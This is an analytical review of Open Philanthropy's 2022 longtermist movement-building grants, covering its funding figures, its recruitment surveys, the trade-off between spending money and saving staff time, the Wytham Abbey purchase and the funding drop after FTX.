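# Open Philanthropy's 2022 review of its longtermist movement-building grants

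## What the team funded and how fast it grew

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a US grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. It has long been the largest funder of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good and act on them. Its chief executives at the time, Holden Karnofsky and Alexander Berger (2022), wrote in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* that it recommended over $400 million in grants in 2021. They described two portfolios, one for health and wellbeing and one based on longtermism, the view that improving the far future, for example by preventing human extinction, is a key moral priority.

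A longtermist funder can pay for direct work on a problem, for example by paying the salary of a researcher who studies how to keep advanced AI systems safe. It can also pay for movement-building, such as a summer school that introduces students to AI safety, which increases the number of people able and willing to do direct work. Movement-building for a single field is called field-building. The two kinds of funding overlap, since good research also draws people in.

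On 10 March 2022 Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's longtermist movement-building grants, published *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement-Building team* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Zabel warned that the post mostly gave a personal perspective and did not represent other teams' views. It covers how the grants had grown, why Zabel had become more confident in them, what had gone wrong, and what the team hoped to fund next.

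Zabel had taken over the area in early 2019 from Nick Beckstead, who worked on it part-time. Bastian Stern and Eli Rose joined in 2020 and Asya Bergal in 2021, making a team of four. They said they aimed to enlarge and support the pool of people well placed to work on longtermist projects. Zabel's main argument for this was that most such projects, in Zabel's experience, had more trouble finding suitable people who shared their goals than finding money.

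### The yearly sums

Zabel gave four figures for the money the team had committed. The growth rates in the last column follow from them.

| Period | Committed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about $17 million | |
| 2020 | about $26 million | up 53% |
| 2021 | about $60 million | up 131% |
| 1 January to 10 March 2022 | more than $65 million | already above all of 2021 |

Between 2019 and 2021, the team's total giving grew to three and a half times its 2019 level, or about 88% a year compounded. The team then committed more in ten weeks than in the whole year before. Zabel hoped that with more grantmakers the team could double its giving "several more times".

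The 2022 figure came with two caveats. First, a fairly small part of it went to regranting programmes, which split one large grant into many smaller ones. That money had not yet reached its final recipients, choosing them would take more of grantmakers' time, and the regranter might later report the same dollars as its own giving. Second, a few unusually large grants had pushed the figure up. Zabel, who was "pretty uncertain" about the total for the year, added that grants of a size once exceptional were becoming more common. Some terms of the new grants were still open.

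The grant records support the point about outliers and suggest that it also applies to 2021. The *Grants Database* of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists a single award of $26 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism in March 2022, two-fifths of the sum Zabel reported for that year so far. The foundation's *Effective Ventures Foundation — Event Venue* records $23.2 million in December 2021 for Wytham Abbey, a conference venue in Oxford. If the 2021 total includes that purchase, as its date implies, excluding it leaves about $37 million and lowers the growth over 2020 from 131% to about 42%.

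Several of the grants in these sums ran for two years, so a jump in commitments can partly reflect longer grants rather than higher annual spending.

Later totals allow a check on the hope of repeated doubling. By mid-2025, Open Philanthropy credited the programme with more than 1,310 grants totalling over $500 million since it began. Subtracting the $103 million from 2019 to 2021 leaves about $400 million for the next three and a half years, or at most about $115 million a year, roughly double the 2021 level. The comparison is rough because Open Philanthropy may have defined the programme's scope differently in 2025 than Zabel did in 2022.

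Zabel put little weight on such totals, which grantmakers call "money moved". Grants differ so much in what they achieve that Zabel thought the totals were a misleading measure of impact. Open Philanthropy has a funding bar, the minimum good per dollar it must expect from a grant to fund it. Even among grants above that bar, Zabel believed the best tenth did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth. By that estimate, if all of the extra $34 million in 2021 had gone to the weakest grants, it would have done no more good than $3.4 million given to the best ones.

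Zabel gave the ratio as an impression, without calculating it. But the warning holds as long as grants vary widely, and anyone who reads the table as a measure of success has to assume that the quality of the average grant held steady while the budget more than tripled. Zabel reported the sums because they were easy to report and "mostly" tracked the growth in projects worth funding, which is harder to count.

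### Established organisations and regranting

The database lists these grants under the team's later name, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. Much of the money went to organisations Open Philanthropy already knew well. The clearest case is the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports local groups. Open Philanthropy gave it about $4.1 million in general support and community-building grants in 2020, $7.5 million in 2021 and $26 million in 2022. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on what it regards as the world's most pressing problems, received $3.5 million in 2020 and, a few months after the review, $3 million for marketing.

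Until February 2022, a committee of staff and outside advisers set the size of the largest EA grants, so the figures for 2019 to 2021 partly reflect its judgment as well as that of Zabel's team. Each member proposed a way to divide a set budget among the grantees, or save some of it, and Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, the organisation had found it hard to understand each grantee well enough to provide proper oversight, given how much of their funding it supplied. The committee decided the 80,000 Hours grant of 2020 and the Centre's $7.5 million of 2021. Open Philanthropy then dissolved it and handed its role to Zabel's team and a new team for EA work on global health. The steepest rise in the Centre's funding, to $26 million, came a month later.

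Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support* describes the regranting money in Zabel's first caveat. In February 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $7.8 million over two years for the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Asya Bergal, a member of Zabel's team, chaired the Long-Term Future Fund at the end of 2021. The fund's grant report for that period, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, lists about $2.1 million for 34 grantees and says that 54% of the applications that passed a first screening were accepted. Regranting spread the decisions over more people, though in this case they were not entirely separate from Zabel's team.

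Open Philanthropy also made large grants for video. It gave $2.3 million to Should We Studio, and $2.6 million to Kurzgesagt, a popular science channel on YouTube, to make and translate videos.

### The open calls

By 2022 the team was also inviting applications from people it did not know. Zabel listed four such open calls, with more to come.

The largest amount went to early-career funding, which pays individuals to study or try out work that bears on the long-term future. Open Philanthropy's *Early-Career Funding for Improving the Long-Term Future* puts the February 2022 round at $4.8 million over two years. Bastian Stern ran another round of about $1.8 million. The undergraduate scholarships went to international students at US and British universities, who often cannot get the financial aid open to domestic students. Open Philanthropy estimated the 2022 awards at $2.2 million, a figure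 it revised in 2024 because tuition and exchange rates had been uncertain.

Course development grants were much smaller. They paid academics to prepare university courses on subjects such as AI risk and pandemics: $19,000 to William D'Alessandro, $33,000 for a course at the University of Southern California, $50,300 for one at Michigan, and $85,000 for Michael Specter's at MIT.

The fourth call, *Open Philanthropy is seeking proposals for outreach projects* (Bergal and Zabel, 2021), sought programmes, such as camps, workshops and fellowships, for people aged roughly 15 to 25 who seem unusually gifted in fields like science, philosophy or debate. It also sought projects to bring good writing and video about longtermist ideas to large audiences. Bergal and Zabel argued for starting young partly on the basis of a survey of about 200 people whom their advisers thought capable of good longtermist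 work. They set no deadline or budget limit, welcomed budgets in the millions, and offered to pay people for three months to develop an idea. They also warned that the programmes could harm young people by exposing them to bad experiences, and that careless presentation could alienate people who might otherwise have been sympathetic.

About a year later, in August 2022, the team published the results. It had received 94 applications, of which about 24 had no apparent connection with effective altruism or longtermism. Of the other 70, it funded 25, rejected 28 and referred 15 to the Infrastructure Fund or the Long-Term Future Fund, both of which it had just given money for regranting. One application was still under review, and one applicant had apparently withdrawn. The team funded 36% of the relevant applications, or 47% of those it decided itself.

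The 25 successful projects received more than $5 million in total, an average of more than $200,000 each. They included a new magazine called *Asterisk* ($730,000), a summer fellowship for school debaters called the Apollo Fellowship (about $322,000), and an essay contest on *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about existential risk ($195,470). The team said that the number and quality of applications, rather than money, limited the programme.

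The open calls were small compared with the grants to established organisations. The early-career round of February 2022, that year's undergraduate scholarships and the first year of the outreach call totalled a little over $12 million, less than half of the Centre's single award. They matter more as a change in method than as a source of the growth shown in the table.

### Which AI safety grants were the team's

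Most of the $65 million did not go to AI safety, even though many longtermists regard AI as the greatest danger. Open Philanthropy had a separate programme, Potential Risks from Advanced AI, which made the best-known safety grants of the period, including several for field-building.

| Grant | Amount | Programme |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research, general support (2021) | $9,420,000 | AI |
| Centre for the Governance of AI, field-building | $2,537,600 | AI |
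| SERI MATS, which pairs newcomers with safety researchers (first grant, 2021) | $195,000 | AI |
| Harvard AI Safety Office, via the Centre for Effective Altruism (August 2022) | $250,000 | AI |
| Rational Animations, YouTube videos (2021) | $285,000 | Movement-building |
| Century Fellowship, 2022 cohort | $1,889,027 | Movement-building |

The AI programme also ran its own call for proposals in 2021, for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Open Philanthropy offered up to $750,000 per project over at most two years, and awarded about $14.5 million for such research in April 2022. Beckstead and Bergal wrote part of that call, so the two programmes had some people in common, even where their accounts were separate.

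Zabel's team funded AI safety work less directly. Rational Animations got its grant through the outreach call. The grant text, as copied in Longterm Wiki's *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs (2021)*, lists AI risk first but also includes rationality and effective altruism. The Century Fellowship, a two-year award that Open Philanthropy opened in 2022, supports people early in their careers, whatever long-term problem they choose. Several of the first cohort chose AI. Open Philanthropy lists among them Joshua Clymer, who took leave from a mathematics degree to work on safety research, and Julia Karbing, who was starting a field-building group called the AI Safety Hub. The fellowship paid Karbing, while the AI programme gave the Hub a $235,000 start-up grant in September 2022.

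Some grants cannot be assigned to a single cause. Good Ventures labels an October 2021 grant of $250,275 for high-school courses on neural networks as both longtermism and AI risk. General support for an organization like 80,000 Hours, which steers some of its readers towards AI safety, cannot be divided by cause. The team's total contribution to the field therefore cannot be calculated exactly. The grants with AI in their description give a minimum, to which an unknown share of the much larger general grants should be added.

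## Whether the grants brought people into the work

Zabel was confident in the grants because of the finding that they had mostly been recruiting promising people "at reasonable rates". Zabel therefore concluded that most of what the team wanted to fund would clear the funding bar, so it could spend less time evaluating grants and more time creating new things to fund.

The evidence was a survey from 2020, some unpublished analysis and the team's growing familiarity with the grantees, including the grantees' own research into their impact. Zabel wrote that a fifth evaluation of a grantee is likely to be much less informative than the first. Outsiders can examine only the survey results, and the team withheld some of those to protect respondents' privacy and avoid publicly ranking organisations.

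Zabel gave no figures for how many people joined who would not have joined otherwise or for what it cost to reach them, both of which are needed to calculate a rate of recruitment.

### The 2020 survey

Eli Rose and Zabel ran the survey between September and November 2020. Rose writes in *Introduction & Takeaways* that it was meant to find out which efforts had brought people into longtermist work and helped them do more good there. The team based its call for outreach projects on this survey.

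Only people the team invited could take part. Advisers in fields such as AI safety, biosecurity and movement-building recommended candidates, and Zabel then adjusted the list. According to Open Philanthropy's account of the method, a typical candidate did longtermist work or wanted to, and had risen in the team's or the advisers' estimation since mid-2017. A candidate was supposed to be promising enough that an adviser would give up a one-time donation of $150,000 to the adviser's second-favourite organisation to stop a magical force from barring that person from the field. The team invited 242 people and 217 answered, about 90%. Each received $200 for completing a questionnaire that took roughly three hours.

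*Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) reports that 61% of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities and that 39% had a doctorate or were working towards one.

Without seeing a list of organisations, respondents first wrote down what had happened since their early teens that most increased the good they expected to do, compared with peers of similar ability and background. Then they picked the four most important factors. Later they rated each item on a list of 34 organisations, bodies of writing and meeting places. "Slightly helped" earned 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, with matching negative scores for hindrance. Respondents were supposed to choose "helped a lot" at most three times. The team called the totals impact points.

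Rose also calculated the scores with each respondent weighted by a guess at how much good their career would do. A respondent with a weight of 100 counted as much as four with a weight of 25. A few internal advisers and the Committee for Effective Altruism Support made the guesses.

Respondents gave organisations 60–70% of the impact they credited to the 34 items, books and other content 20–30%, and meetup groups and discussion platforms 10–20%. University groups received 65–75% of the impact credited to EA groups of all kinds, and the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 40–55%. Rose puts those four at 44% when every respondent counts equally and 53% with the weights. The four had an advantage because some groups at comparable universities started only in 2016 or later. A fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited.

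Groups and platforms together received at most 20% of the credit, so university groups can have received no more than about 15%. But the ranking depended heavily on how the team asked. When respondents named their own four factors, they named EA groups more often than anything else on the list.

The percentages also leave out factors that were not on the list. Only about 38% of the factors people named themselves were listed items or specific individuals. Open Philanthropy judged that 45–50% had a clear link to effective altruism or neighbouring ideas. The rest were things like a supportive family or an open-minded temperament.

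### How far the 2020 answers support the claim

The survey collected mostly success stories, which Rose called a big limitation. Suppose two workshops each helped five people who now do good research, but one had 20 participants and the other had 200, many of whom left disliking the subject. If only the ten researchers answer the survey, the two workshops get the same score.

The invitation rules added to the problem. The team looked for people who knew enough about effective altruism, or had close enough ties to someone in the movement, that a long personal questionnaire would not seem odd to them. A researcher who came to AI safety through an ordinary doctorate and had never met anyone in the movement was unlikely to be invited. In effect, the team chose people partly for their contact with effective altruism and then asked them whether effective altruism had mattered. Some of the advisers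 who recommended them worked at organisations on the list. The high response rate does not correct this bias, because it covers only people the team had invited.

Respondents also knew that a major funder would read their answers with their names attached. Open Philanthropy ranked first or second when respondents worked from the list but 13th or 15th when they did not, and Rose suggested that readers mostly ignore its rank. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth gave inconsistent answers, naming one item among the most important factors in their lives and then preferring a different one after seeing the list.

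The team itself judged which recruits were "promising". OpenAI scored much better with the weights than without them, because its employees tended to have high weights and credit their employer. Someone who believes OpenAI has made AI more dangerous would see the same answers as evidence of harm.

Rose thought that most of the influences in the survey fell between 2015 and 2018, before Zabel took over and the budget grew. The answers therefore mainly concern what grantees did before the grants in Zabel's totals. Applying them to the later grants requires assuming that organisations such as 80,000 Hours recruited about as well per dollar with a large budget as with a small one. This is more plausible for an annual conference than for the scholarships and video channels that the team began funding later.

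Rose had foreseen most of these problems. The survey began with an open question as a check on leading questions, and Rose advised readers to give roughly equal weight to four ways of scoring the answers, two of which did not use the list. The main results did not change much without the 30% of respondents with the lowest weights, who tended to be those the advisers knew least about. The instructions urged people to criticise freely, even on a gut feeling, but less than 10% of the points were negative for all but a few items. Rose also argued that the 217 people were a substantial fraction of everyone who fitted the description, so it was worth knowing if even five of them named the same programme. The team treated the results as "inputs into our models" about what works, alongside other evidence.

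These replies address the concern about leading questions better than the concern about missing people. Respondents said whether something else would have had the same effect on them, but none of the four published scores uses those answers. The other evidence was not fully independent either. Zabel relied partly on grantees' research into their own impact, and 80,000 Hours has cited the 2020 survey as evidence of its own impact. Leaders of several organisations on the list, including 80,000 Hours, had commented on the survey's design.

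By March 2022, Zabel had good evidence that the grantees had played a part in the careers of many people the team valued, but it did not show that the grantees had recruited those people at a reasonable rate.

### The 2023 survey

Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023, and Bergal published its main results in March 2026 in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Without a list in front of them, 60% of the 329 respondents named a programme or organisation that the team was funding among the four most important influences on their careers.

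| Influence | Named it in their top four | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| SERI MATS | 6 | 2% |
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals online course | 5 | 2% |

These answers are a better test of the grants Zabel was writing about. They mainly concern influences from 2020 to 2022, when the budget was growing fastest. They also arrived after Zabel had formed a view, so they could have contradicted it, but they broadly did not.

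The counts favour organisations that were already well known, however. The newer programmes at the bottom of the table each had only a handful of mentions, which may be a matter of timing. After the 2020 survey, Rose estimated that people often took two to four years from first hearing of effective altruism to becoming involved enough for an adviser to recommend them. A survey in 2023 would therefore miss many of the people whom a programme first reached in 2021 or 2022. The low counts don't support the newer programmes, but they are only weak evidence against them.

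Bergal warned that the team had found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do movement-building. People who work for such organisations are more likely to credit them. Respondents may also have had the funder's programmes in mind because the funder was asking. Bergal wrote that the team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data, but the published percentages are uncorrected.

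The 60% figure also has a weakness, because Open Philanthropy funded so much of the movement that almost any EA organisation a respondent named was a grantee. Token grants to every remaining group would have raised the percentage without changing anyone's career.

To learn what difference a programme made, one would have to know what its participants would have done without it. The career stories that Bergal collected for the same article, and described as partly cherry-picked, suggest how widely the answers vary:

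- Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Hobbhahn said that it "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS".
- Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, credited friends at Oxford with speeding up an interest in AI safety by perhaps six months, which then led to a summer fellowship.
- Julian Hazell, another grantmaker there, would probably have reached AI governance without the grant and the fellowship that helped, but more slowly.

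All three could have named these influences among their top four, and the review would have counted each answer the same. A better estimate would need a comparison group, such as applicants a fellowship had narrowly rejected.

Bergal did not publish a cost per recruit, and readers cannot calculate one from the survey. The 329 respondents are an unknown fraction of the people the grants reached, many respondents credited several influences, and some grantees also had other funders.

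### Measurability and mistakes

Zabel feared that the team would fall into measurability bias, a preference for grants that come with impressive numbers or credentials, such as those that fund very large numbers of people, sponsor very popular content or involve prestigious figures. Zabel thought all of these could do a lot of good, but on reflection the team leaned slightly towards more targeted work, which helps exceptionally promising people get more involved and settle the questions that matter most. Zabel expected the risk to grow as the team hired more people, because a manager who no longer knows each project well has to rely more on trust and metrics.

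The 2020 survey gives some grounds for the fear. When Rose counted conversations and other direct contact with specific people as a separate category, that category received about 30% of the credit, more than written content and groups combined. The result comes from only one of the four scoring methods, but this kind of influence is hard to count and hard to fund. For example, a well-timed conversation at a conference usually goes unrecorded, even though attendance is easy to report.

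Zabel took the research to suggest that good direct work can recruit people as effectively as movement-building does. A new idea gives other researchers something to work on, and a new organisation creates jobs. A funder that counted only participants in courses and events would miss the people recruited this way.

Zabel regretted asking grantees for too much information for too long, and arguing too timidly for promising bets with little evidence behind them. A team that corrects for this by collecting less data is less likely to pursue impressive figures, but it may take longer to notice that a grant is failing.

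In a comment below the review, Zabel reported feeling "very satisfied" with most of the team's past decisions to make or refuse grants. There were far more grants with "meh results" than refusals that Zabel regretted. Serious errors were rarer and split about evenly between refusals that looked like big misses and grants that had done meaningful harm. Zabel did not check the records closely and named no grants.

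A tally like this probably undercounts the bad refusals. A funder hears when a project it paid for disappoints, but when a project never starts for lack of money, the funder has little evidence that refusing it was a mistake. The overall record could still be good despite the many mediocre grants if the best grants did far more good than the rest, as Zabel believed. The mediocre grants are harder to reconcile with the decision to evaluate less, but Zabel argued that more scrutiny would seldom have changed the decision to fund.

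### The growth test

New movement-building projects were starting much more often than a few years earlier, and Zabel also wanted to see whether the EA and longtermist community began to grow faster in response "in the next year or two". If it did not, Zabel would be "a lot more pessimistic about the value of much of our work". This test had the advantage of not relying on people's memories of what had influenced them, but Zabel did not say how to measure growth or how much would be enough.

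The two years ended in March 2024. Early signs were good, with the number of university EA groups roughly doubling between 2020 and 2022. In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's largest donors and was later convicted of fraud. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that engagement with the Centre for Effective Altruism's programmes declined moderately through 2023 and 2024. Growth returned in 2025, after Zabel's deadline, when the number of people who used the Centre's programmes at least casually rose by about 25%, from 47,000 to 58,000. The more committed groups grew at a similar rate.

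One of the Centre's measures, which comes closer to what Zabel's team was trying to achieve, counts people who had taken part in its programmes in the previous three years and now held a job it considers high-impact. The number rose from about 2,250 in 2024 to about 2,700 in 2025, and Li and colleagues guess that it had also grown by about 20% in 2024. People need time to find such jobs, so these gains partly reflect earlier programmes, whose participants may have kept moving into the work while general engagement fell. Li and colleagues do not claim that the programmes caused the career changes, and about 30% of the 2025 increase came from professionals who already had high-impact jobs when they first took part.

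Taken literally, the test result was unfavorable to the grants, since the best available figures show engagement falling when the two years ended. But the decline is weak evidence about the grants' value, because the FTX scandal could have caused it even if the grants were working well. The earlier growth is also hard to credit to Zabel's team, because FTX's own foundation was funding projects in 2022 too.

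Counts of engagement with effective altruism also miss some of the people the team most wanted to reach. Bergal reports that people now doing useful AI safety work came to it through effective altruism much more often before 2023, and that newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly.

Open Philanthropy announced in early 2024 that Zabel was stepping down after more than five years as team lead. It said Zabel had spent the previous year looking for a chance to explore other options, and did not mention the growth test. The funder kept funding the area, and Bergal puts the team's grants in 2025 at more than $150 million.

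## Whether to spend more money in order to save time

The team had reason to spend less time evaluating the existing grants because Zabel was confident in them and because much more money had become available. Zabel cited Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours on the vast rise in EA funding over a few years. Zabel also suspected that other funders would give more if they saw clearer gaps to fill. People in the movement called this a funding overhang, meaning that there was more money than good projects and people could absorb.

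A funder that pays for its best options first moves on to weaker ones as its budget grows, which lowers its funding bar, the value of the last dollar it spends. Zabel therefore expected grants like the earlier ones to be well above the new bar, which made further checking even less likely to change a decision. Projects that had once looked too expensive might now pass too. The limit on good giving was now the time of people able to find, design and run projects, rather than money.

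Zabel concluded that the team should usually put time-effectiveness, the good done per hour of scarce skilled labour, ahead of cost-effectiveness, the good done per dollar. The hours include those of grantees as well as grantmakers. Ideally, Zabel wrote, the team would convert hours into dollars and compare total costs, but it had no exchange rate it trusted, so putting time-effectiveness first was a rule of thumb.

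### Borderline grants and late changes

Zabel also thought that grantmakers spend too long on grants close to the bar, which are the hardest to decide. If a grantmaker expects a grant to do about as much good as the next-best use of the money, funding it and refusing it have nearly the same expected result. Zabel would rather use those hours to create a new programme, help a promising grantee or share information with other funders.

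This works only if the estimate is fairly reliable. Suppose a grant is equally likely to do 10 units more good than the bar requires or 10 units less. On average it exactly meets the bar, so without further information it doesn't matter whether the grantmaker funds it. But a grantmaker who learned which was true would fund it only in the good case, and would gain 5 units on average. Investigation is therefore most valuable for grants that are both borderline and very uncertain. Zabel accepted that a closer look occasionally reveals a grant to be excellent or harmful, but thought this "pretty rare" and gave no figures.

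Zabel thought the team changed course too late and should have hired more people sooner, with a slightly lower bar and more willingness to let go of those who did not fit. Zabel also reported being slow to prioritize saving time and to tell grantees about the change. The team took on so many projects that people often could not give full attention to one that deserved it. Zabel attributed some of this to worry about reputation and to the discomfort of backing grants or hires that might go badly.

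The advice to hire faster was not meant for everyone. In the comments, Zabel said the team had been much more cautious than the average EA organisation. Zabel often told grantees with inexperienced leaders to be more careful, because new founders tend to assume that assigning a task ensures it will be done well. Fast hiring is safer when the work is well defined and easy to check, and when the manager is experienced and willing to fire someone.

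### Career advice or scholarships

Zabel illustrated the trade-off between money and time with two ways of changing someone's career. A grant to 80,000 Hours pays for advisers, who talk to people about their career options. A scholarship gives money to a student to make a certain career path easier or more attractive. Per career change, advice takes a moderate amount of money, a little of the team's time and a lot of the advisers' time. Scholarships take a lot of money, a moderate amount of the team's time and no adviser time. Zabel expected scholarships to achieve less per dollar but more per hour.

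Zabel gave no figures. The ones in this table are invented to show how the comparison works.

| Cost per career change | Programme A (advice) | Programme B (scholarship) |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Skilled time | 40 hours | 10 hours |
| Total if an hour is worth $1,000 | $60,000 | $70,000 |
| Total if an hour is worth $2,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |

Programme B costs $40,000 more and saves 30 hours. It is the better choice only if an hour is worth more than $40,000 divided by 30, or about $1,333.

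That threshold depends on what else the money could do. Suppose funding shrinks, so that each remaining dollar could do twice as much good elsewhere, while an hour of skilled work does as much good as before. The $40,000 could now do as much good elsewhere as $80,000 could before, so the threshold doubles to about $2,667 an hour in the old dollars. A funder that valued an hour at $2,000 would have chosen B before the change and should choose A after it.

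Zabel still took cost into account. A funder that looked only at output per hour would choose B at any price, even $6 million per career change. When a commenter took the argument to mean that scholarships were worth funding only for their time-effectiveness, Zabel replied that at least many of them were cost-effective enough to fund on that basis alone. They did less good per dollar than advice, but 80,000 Hours could not use unlimited money for advising, so funding scholarships did not take money away from it.

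The new measure therefore changed what the team worked on more than which grants it approved. Zabel also applied it to other people's choices. Someone might do more good per dollar by mentoring a few promising people on a low salary, but more per hour by setting up a large advertising campaign for a good piece of writing. In early 2022, Zabel thought the campaign might be the better choice.

### The case against free spending

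Critics of free spending thought such comparisons left out important drawbacks. Generous funding attracts people who want the money, and it gives applicants a reason to sound more convinced than they are. A funder looking for people who share its goals must then spend more time working out who is sincere. In a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about conference venues, one commenter preferred plain buildings partly because they deter grifters.

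Having plenty of money to spend can also distort people's judgment. The same commenter suspected self-serving bias when people more easily think of reasons to give their own organisation a luxurious venue than reasons not to. A reader of the review worried that grantmakers would come to rely on applicants' names and reputations, since investigating a stranger takes longer. Zabel agreed that this risk needed close watching.

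Damage to reputation is especially easy for a funder to overlook because much of it affects other people. A student group's leader may lose members over a purchase made by strangers and spend hours defending it. In the invented example, if each scholarship caused 10 extra hours of screening and explanation, programme B would save only 20 hours and the threshold would rise from $1,333 to $2,000.

Defenders replied that saving money has downsides too. One of them, whose organisation was sponsoring a similar venue near Prague, argued that in late 2021 billions of dollars were committed to reducing existential risk but fewer than a thousand people worked on it, so it made sense to spend money to save their time. Zabel thought funders should rarely reject a good grant because of how it might look, since the habit is hard to limit and can do surprising harm. These are good replies to the view that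 expensive projects are wrong in themselves, but they do not show that grantmakers had considered the effects on applicants, on their own judgment or on bystanders.

### Wytham Abbey

The purchase of Wytham Abbey, a manor house, was a test case for most of these arguments. In November 2021, Open Philanthropy committed the money to Effective Ventures, the charity that the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours were then legally part of. Zabel investigated the grant but did not mention it in the review four months later.

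Open Philanthropy made two grants totalling £17.3 million (the $23.2 million in the grant records) to buy, renovate and run the house. The purchase was completed on 1 April 2022. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2022) lists the cost of the house as £14,976,340.

Zabel later explained the reasoning on the Forum. The team's survey suggested that in-person events had influenced many careers, and the number of events was growing fast. Suitable venues filled up far in advance and often cost $30,000 to $100,000 per event. Organisers had to learn the layout of each new building, and sometimes had to move an event after it had started. Cheaper venues farther away took up more of busy people's time. The team was also experimenting with approving proposals by default if they were ready to go.

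Because Effective Ventures could resell the house, the team modelled the money at stake as low millions of dollars. The team would not have been surprised by a financial loss, but thought losing most of the investment was unlikely.

The team had doubts even at the time. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who was driving the project, did not want to be the main person overseeing the house. The team also worried that renovation might take more time and money than Cotton-Barratt forecast, that the plans for events might be too vague, and that the process might be moving too quickly. More investigation could have reduced each of these doubts. Zabel's rule that more investigation seldom changes a decision came largely from repeated grants to organisations the team knew well, so it was a poor guide to an unusual purchase of this size.

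Zabel and Cotton-Barratt were both trustees of Effective Ventures. One critic with 12 years' experience in nonprofits was astounded that a trustee of the recipient had assessed a grant of more than £10 million when a colleague could have done it. Another commenter replied that Zabel had no personal interest in the outcome and that a board seat gives a large funder better information. That reply answers any suspicion of personal gain, but someone with duties to both organisations may still judge a fellow trustee's proposal too kindly.

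Effective Ventures did not list the grant among the related-party transactions in its 2022 accounts. Its later *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025) does state that Zabel, who had left the board in March 2024, and Eli Rose, who was still on it, had "significant influence" over some of Open Philanthropy's funding decisions about the charity's projects.

Max Daniel of Open Philanthropy later evaluated whether to keep funding the venue. Daniel concluded that the benefits of past events did not justify the running costs under the funding bar at the time, though they comfortably would have under the lower bar of 2021. This comparison excluded what the money tied up in the house could have done elsewhere. Daniel saw some reasons to expect improvement, but a shortage of bedrooms and bathrooms limited the events the house could host. Daniel recommended ending the funding and selling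 the house. Public relations was among the ten most important considerations, but not the top three.

Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, instead regretted not objecting to the grant in 2021. Berger had considered only the risk to Open Philanthropy, and missed that an "effective altruist castle" would come to symbolize hypocrisy and harm people who had no part in buying it. Berger was not much troubled that the grant fell below the later bar, because a funder whose grants all still look good after its expected funding halves has probably been too cautious.

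In summer 2024, Effective Ventures tried to sell the house for what it had paid, then cut the price sharply on the advice of property experts. It completed the sale in November 2025 for £6 million, 40% of the purchase price. The loss was about £9 million, not counting renovation, running costs or what the money could have earned elsewhere. Effective Ventures recorded a write-down of only £8.6 million because depreciation had already lowered the book value. In the year to June 2025, when the house hosted no events, it moved about £280,000 from its central funds to cover running costs.

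At the exchange rate of the original grants, the loss on the house was about $12 million, well above the low millions in the team's model. Daniel called the story tragic and blamed events beyond anyone's control. The fall in funding explains why the venue no longer cleared the bar, but the resale price depended on the market for country houses. Before the sale, one critic had warned that a luxurious property might not sell for its original price. A defender had expected the charity to recover at least half its money even in the worst market. The team was right that a house keeps some of its value, but it underestimated how much the house could lose.

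### The fall in funding

The conditions behind Zabel's argument lasted about eight months after the review. FTX collapsed in November 2022, ending the Future Fund, the FTX foundation's longtermist grant programme, which had been inviting applications when Zabel wrote. Shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company and the main source of Moskovitz's wealth, had also dropped. Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value during 2022. Open Philanthropy also opened a programme for Future Fund grantees affected by the collapse.

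That November, Holden Karnofsky announced a pause on most new longtermist commitments. To set a new bar, Open Philanthropy ranked nearly all its longtermist grants from the previous 18 months and some from FTX-linked funders. The basic question was which of two grants it would make if it could make only one. It then divided the list into tiers and chose a cut-off that let spending roughly double before reaching a rate that would use up the capital in about 20 years.

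About 40% of the money Open Philanthropy had granted in those 18 months would have passed the new bar outright. Another 30% would have passed only under certain conditions, for example if the grant took little time to investigate. Karnofsky's best single estimate was that 55% would have qualified. These figures cover all the longtermist programmes, and the share for Zabel's team is unknown because Karnofsky did not publish the ranking. Zabel had expected most of what the team wanted to fund to clear the bar. Since only about half of recent longtermist spending would have cleared the new one, careful evaluation could again change many decisions.

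Despite the higher bar, Berger reported a record of more than $650 million in recommended grants for 2022 and expected more than $700 million for 2023. Karnofsky expected longtermist funding to hold steady or grow, because so many good projects now lacked other funders. Time still mattered, since a grant in the conditional group was more likely to be approved if it was quick to assess. But each dollar had become more valuable, which weakened the case for spending money to save time.

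### The money expected from AI companies

By 2026 there was again the prospect of large new donations, this time from shareholders in AI companies. Berger said in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that new giving could reach about $40 billion a year if Anthropic and OpenAI both listed their shares and the new donors spent 10% of their assets annually. He based this figure on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the listings would create $370 billion in charitable assets.

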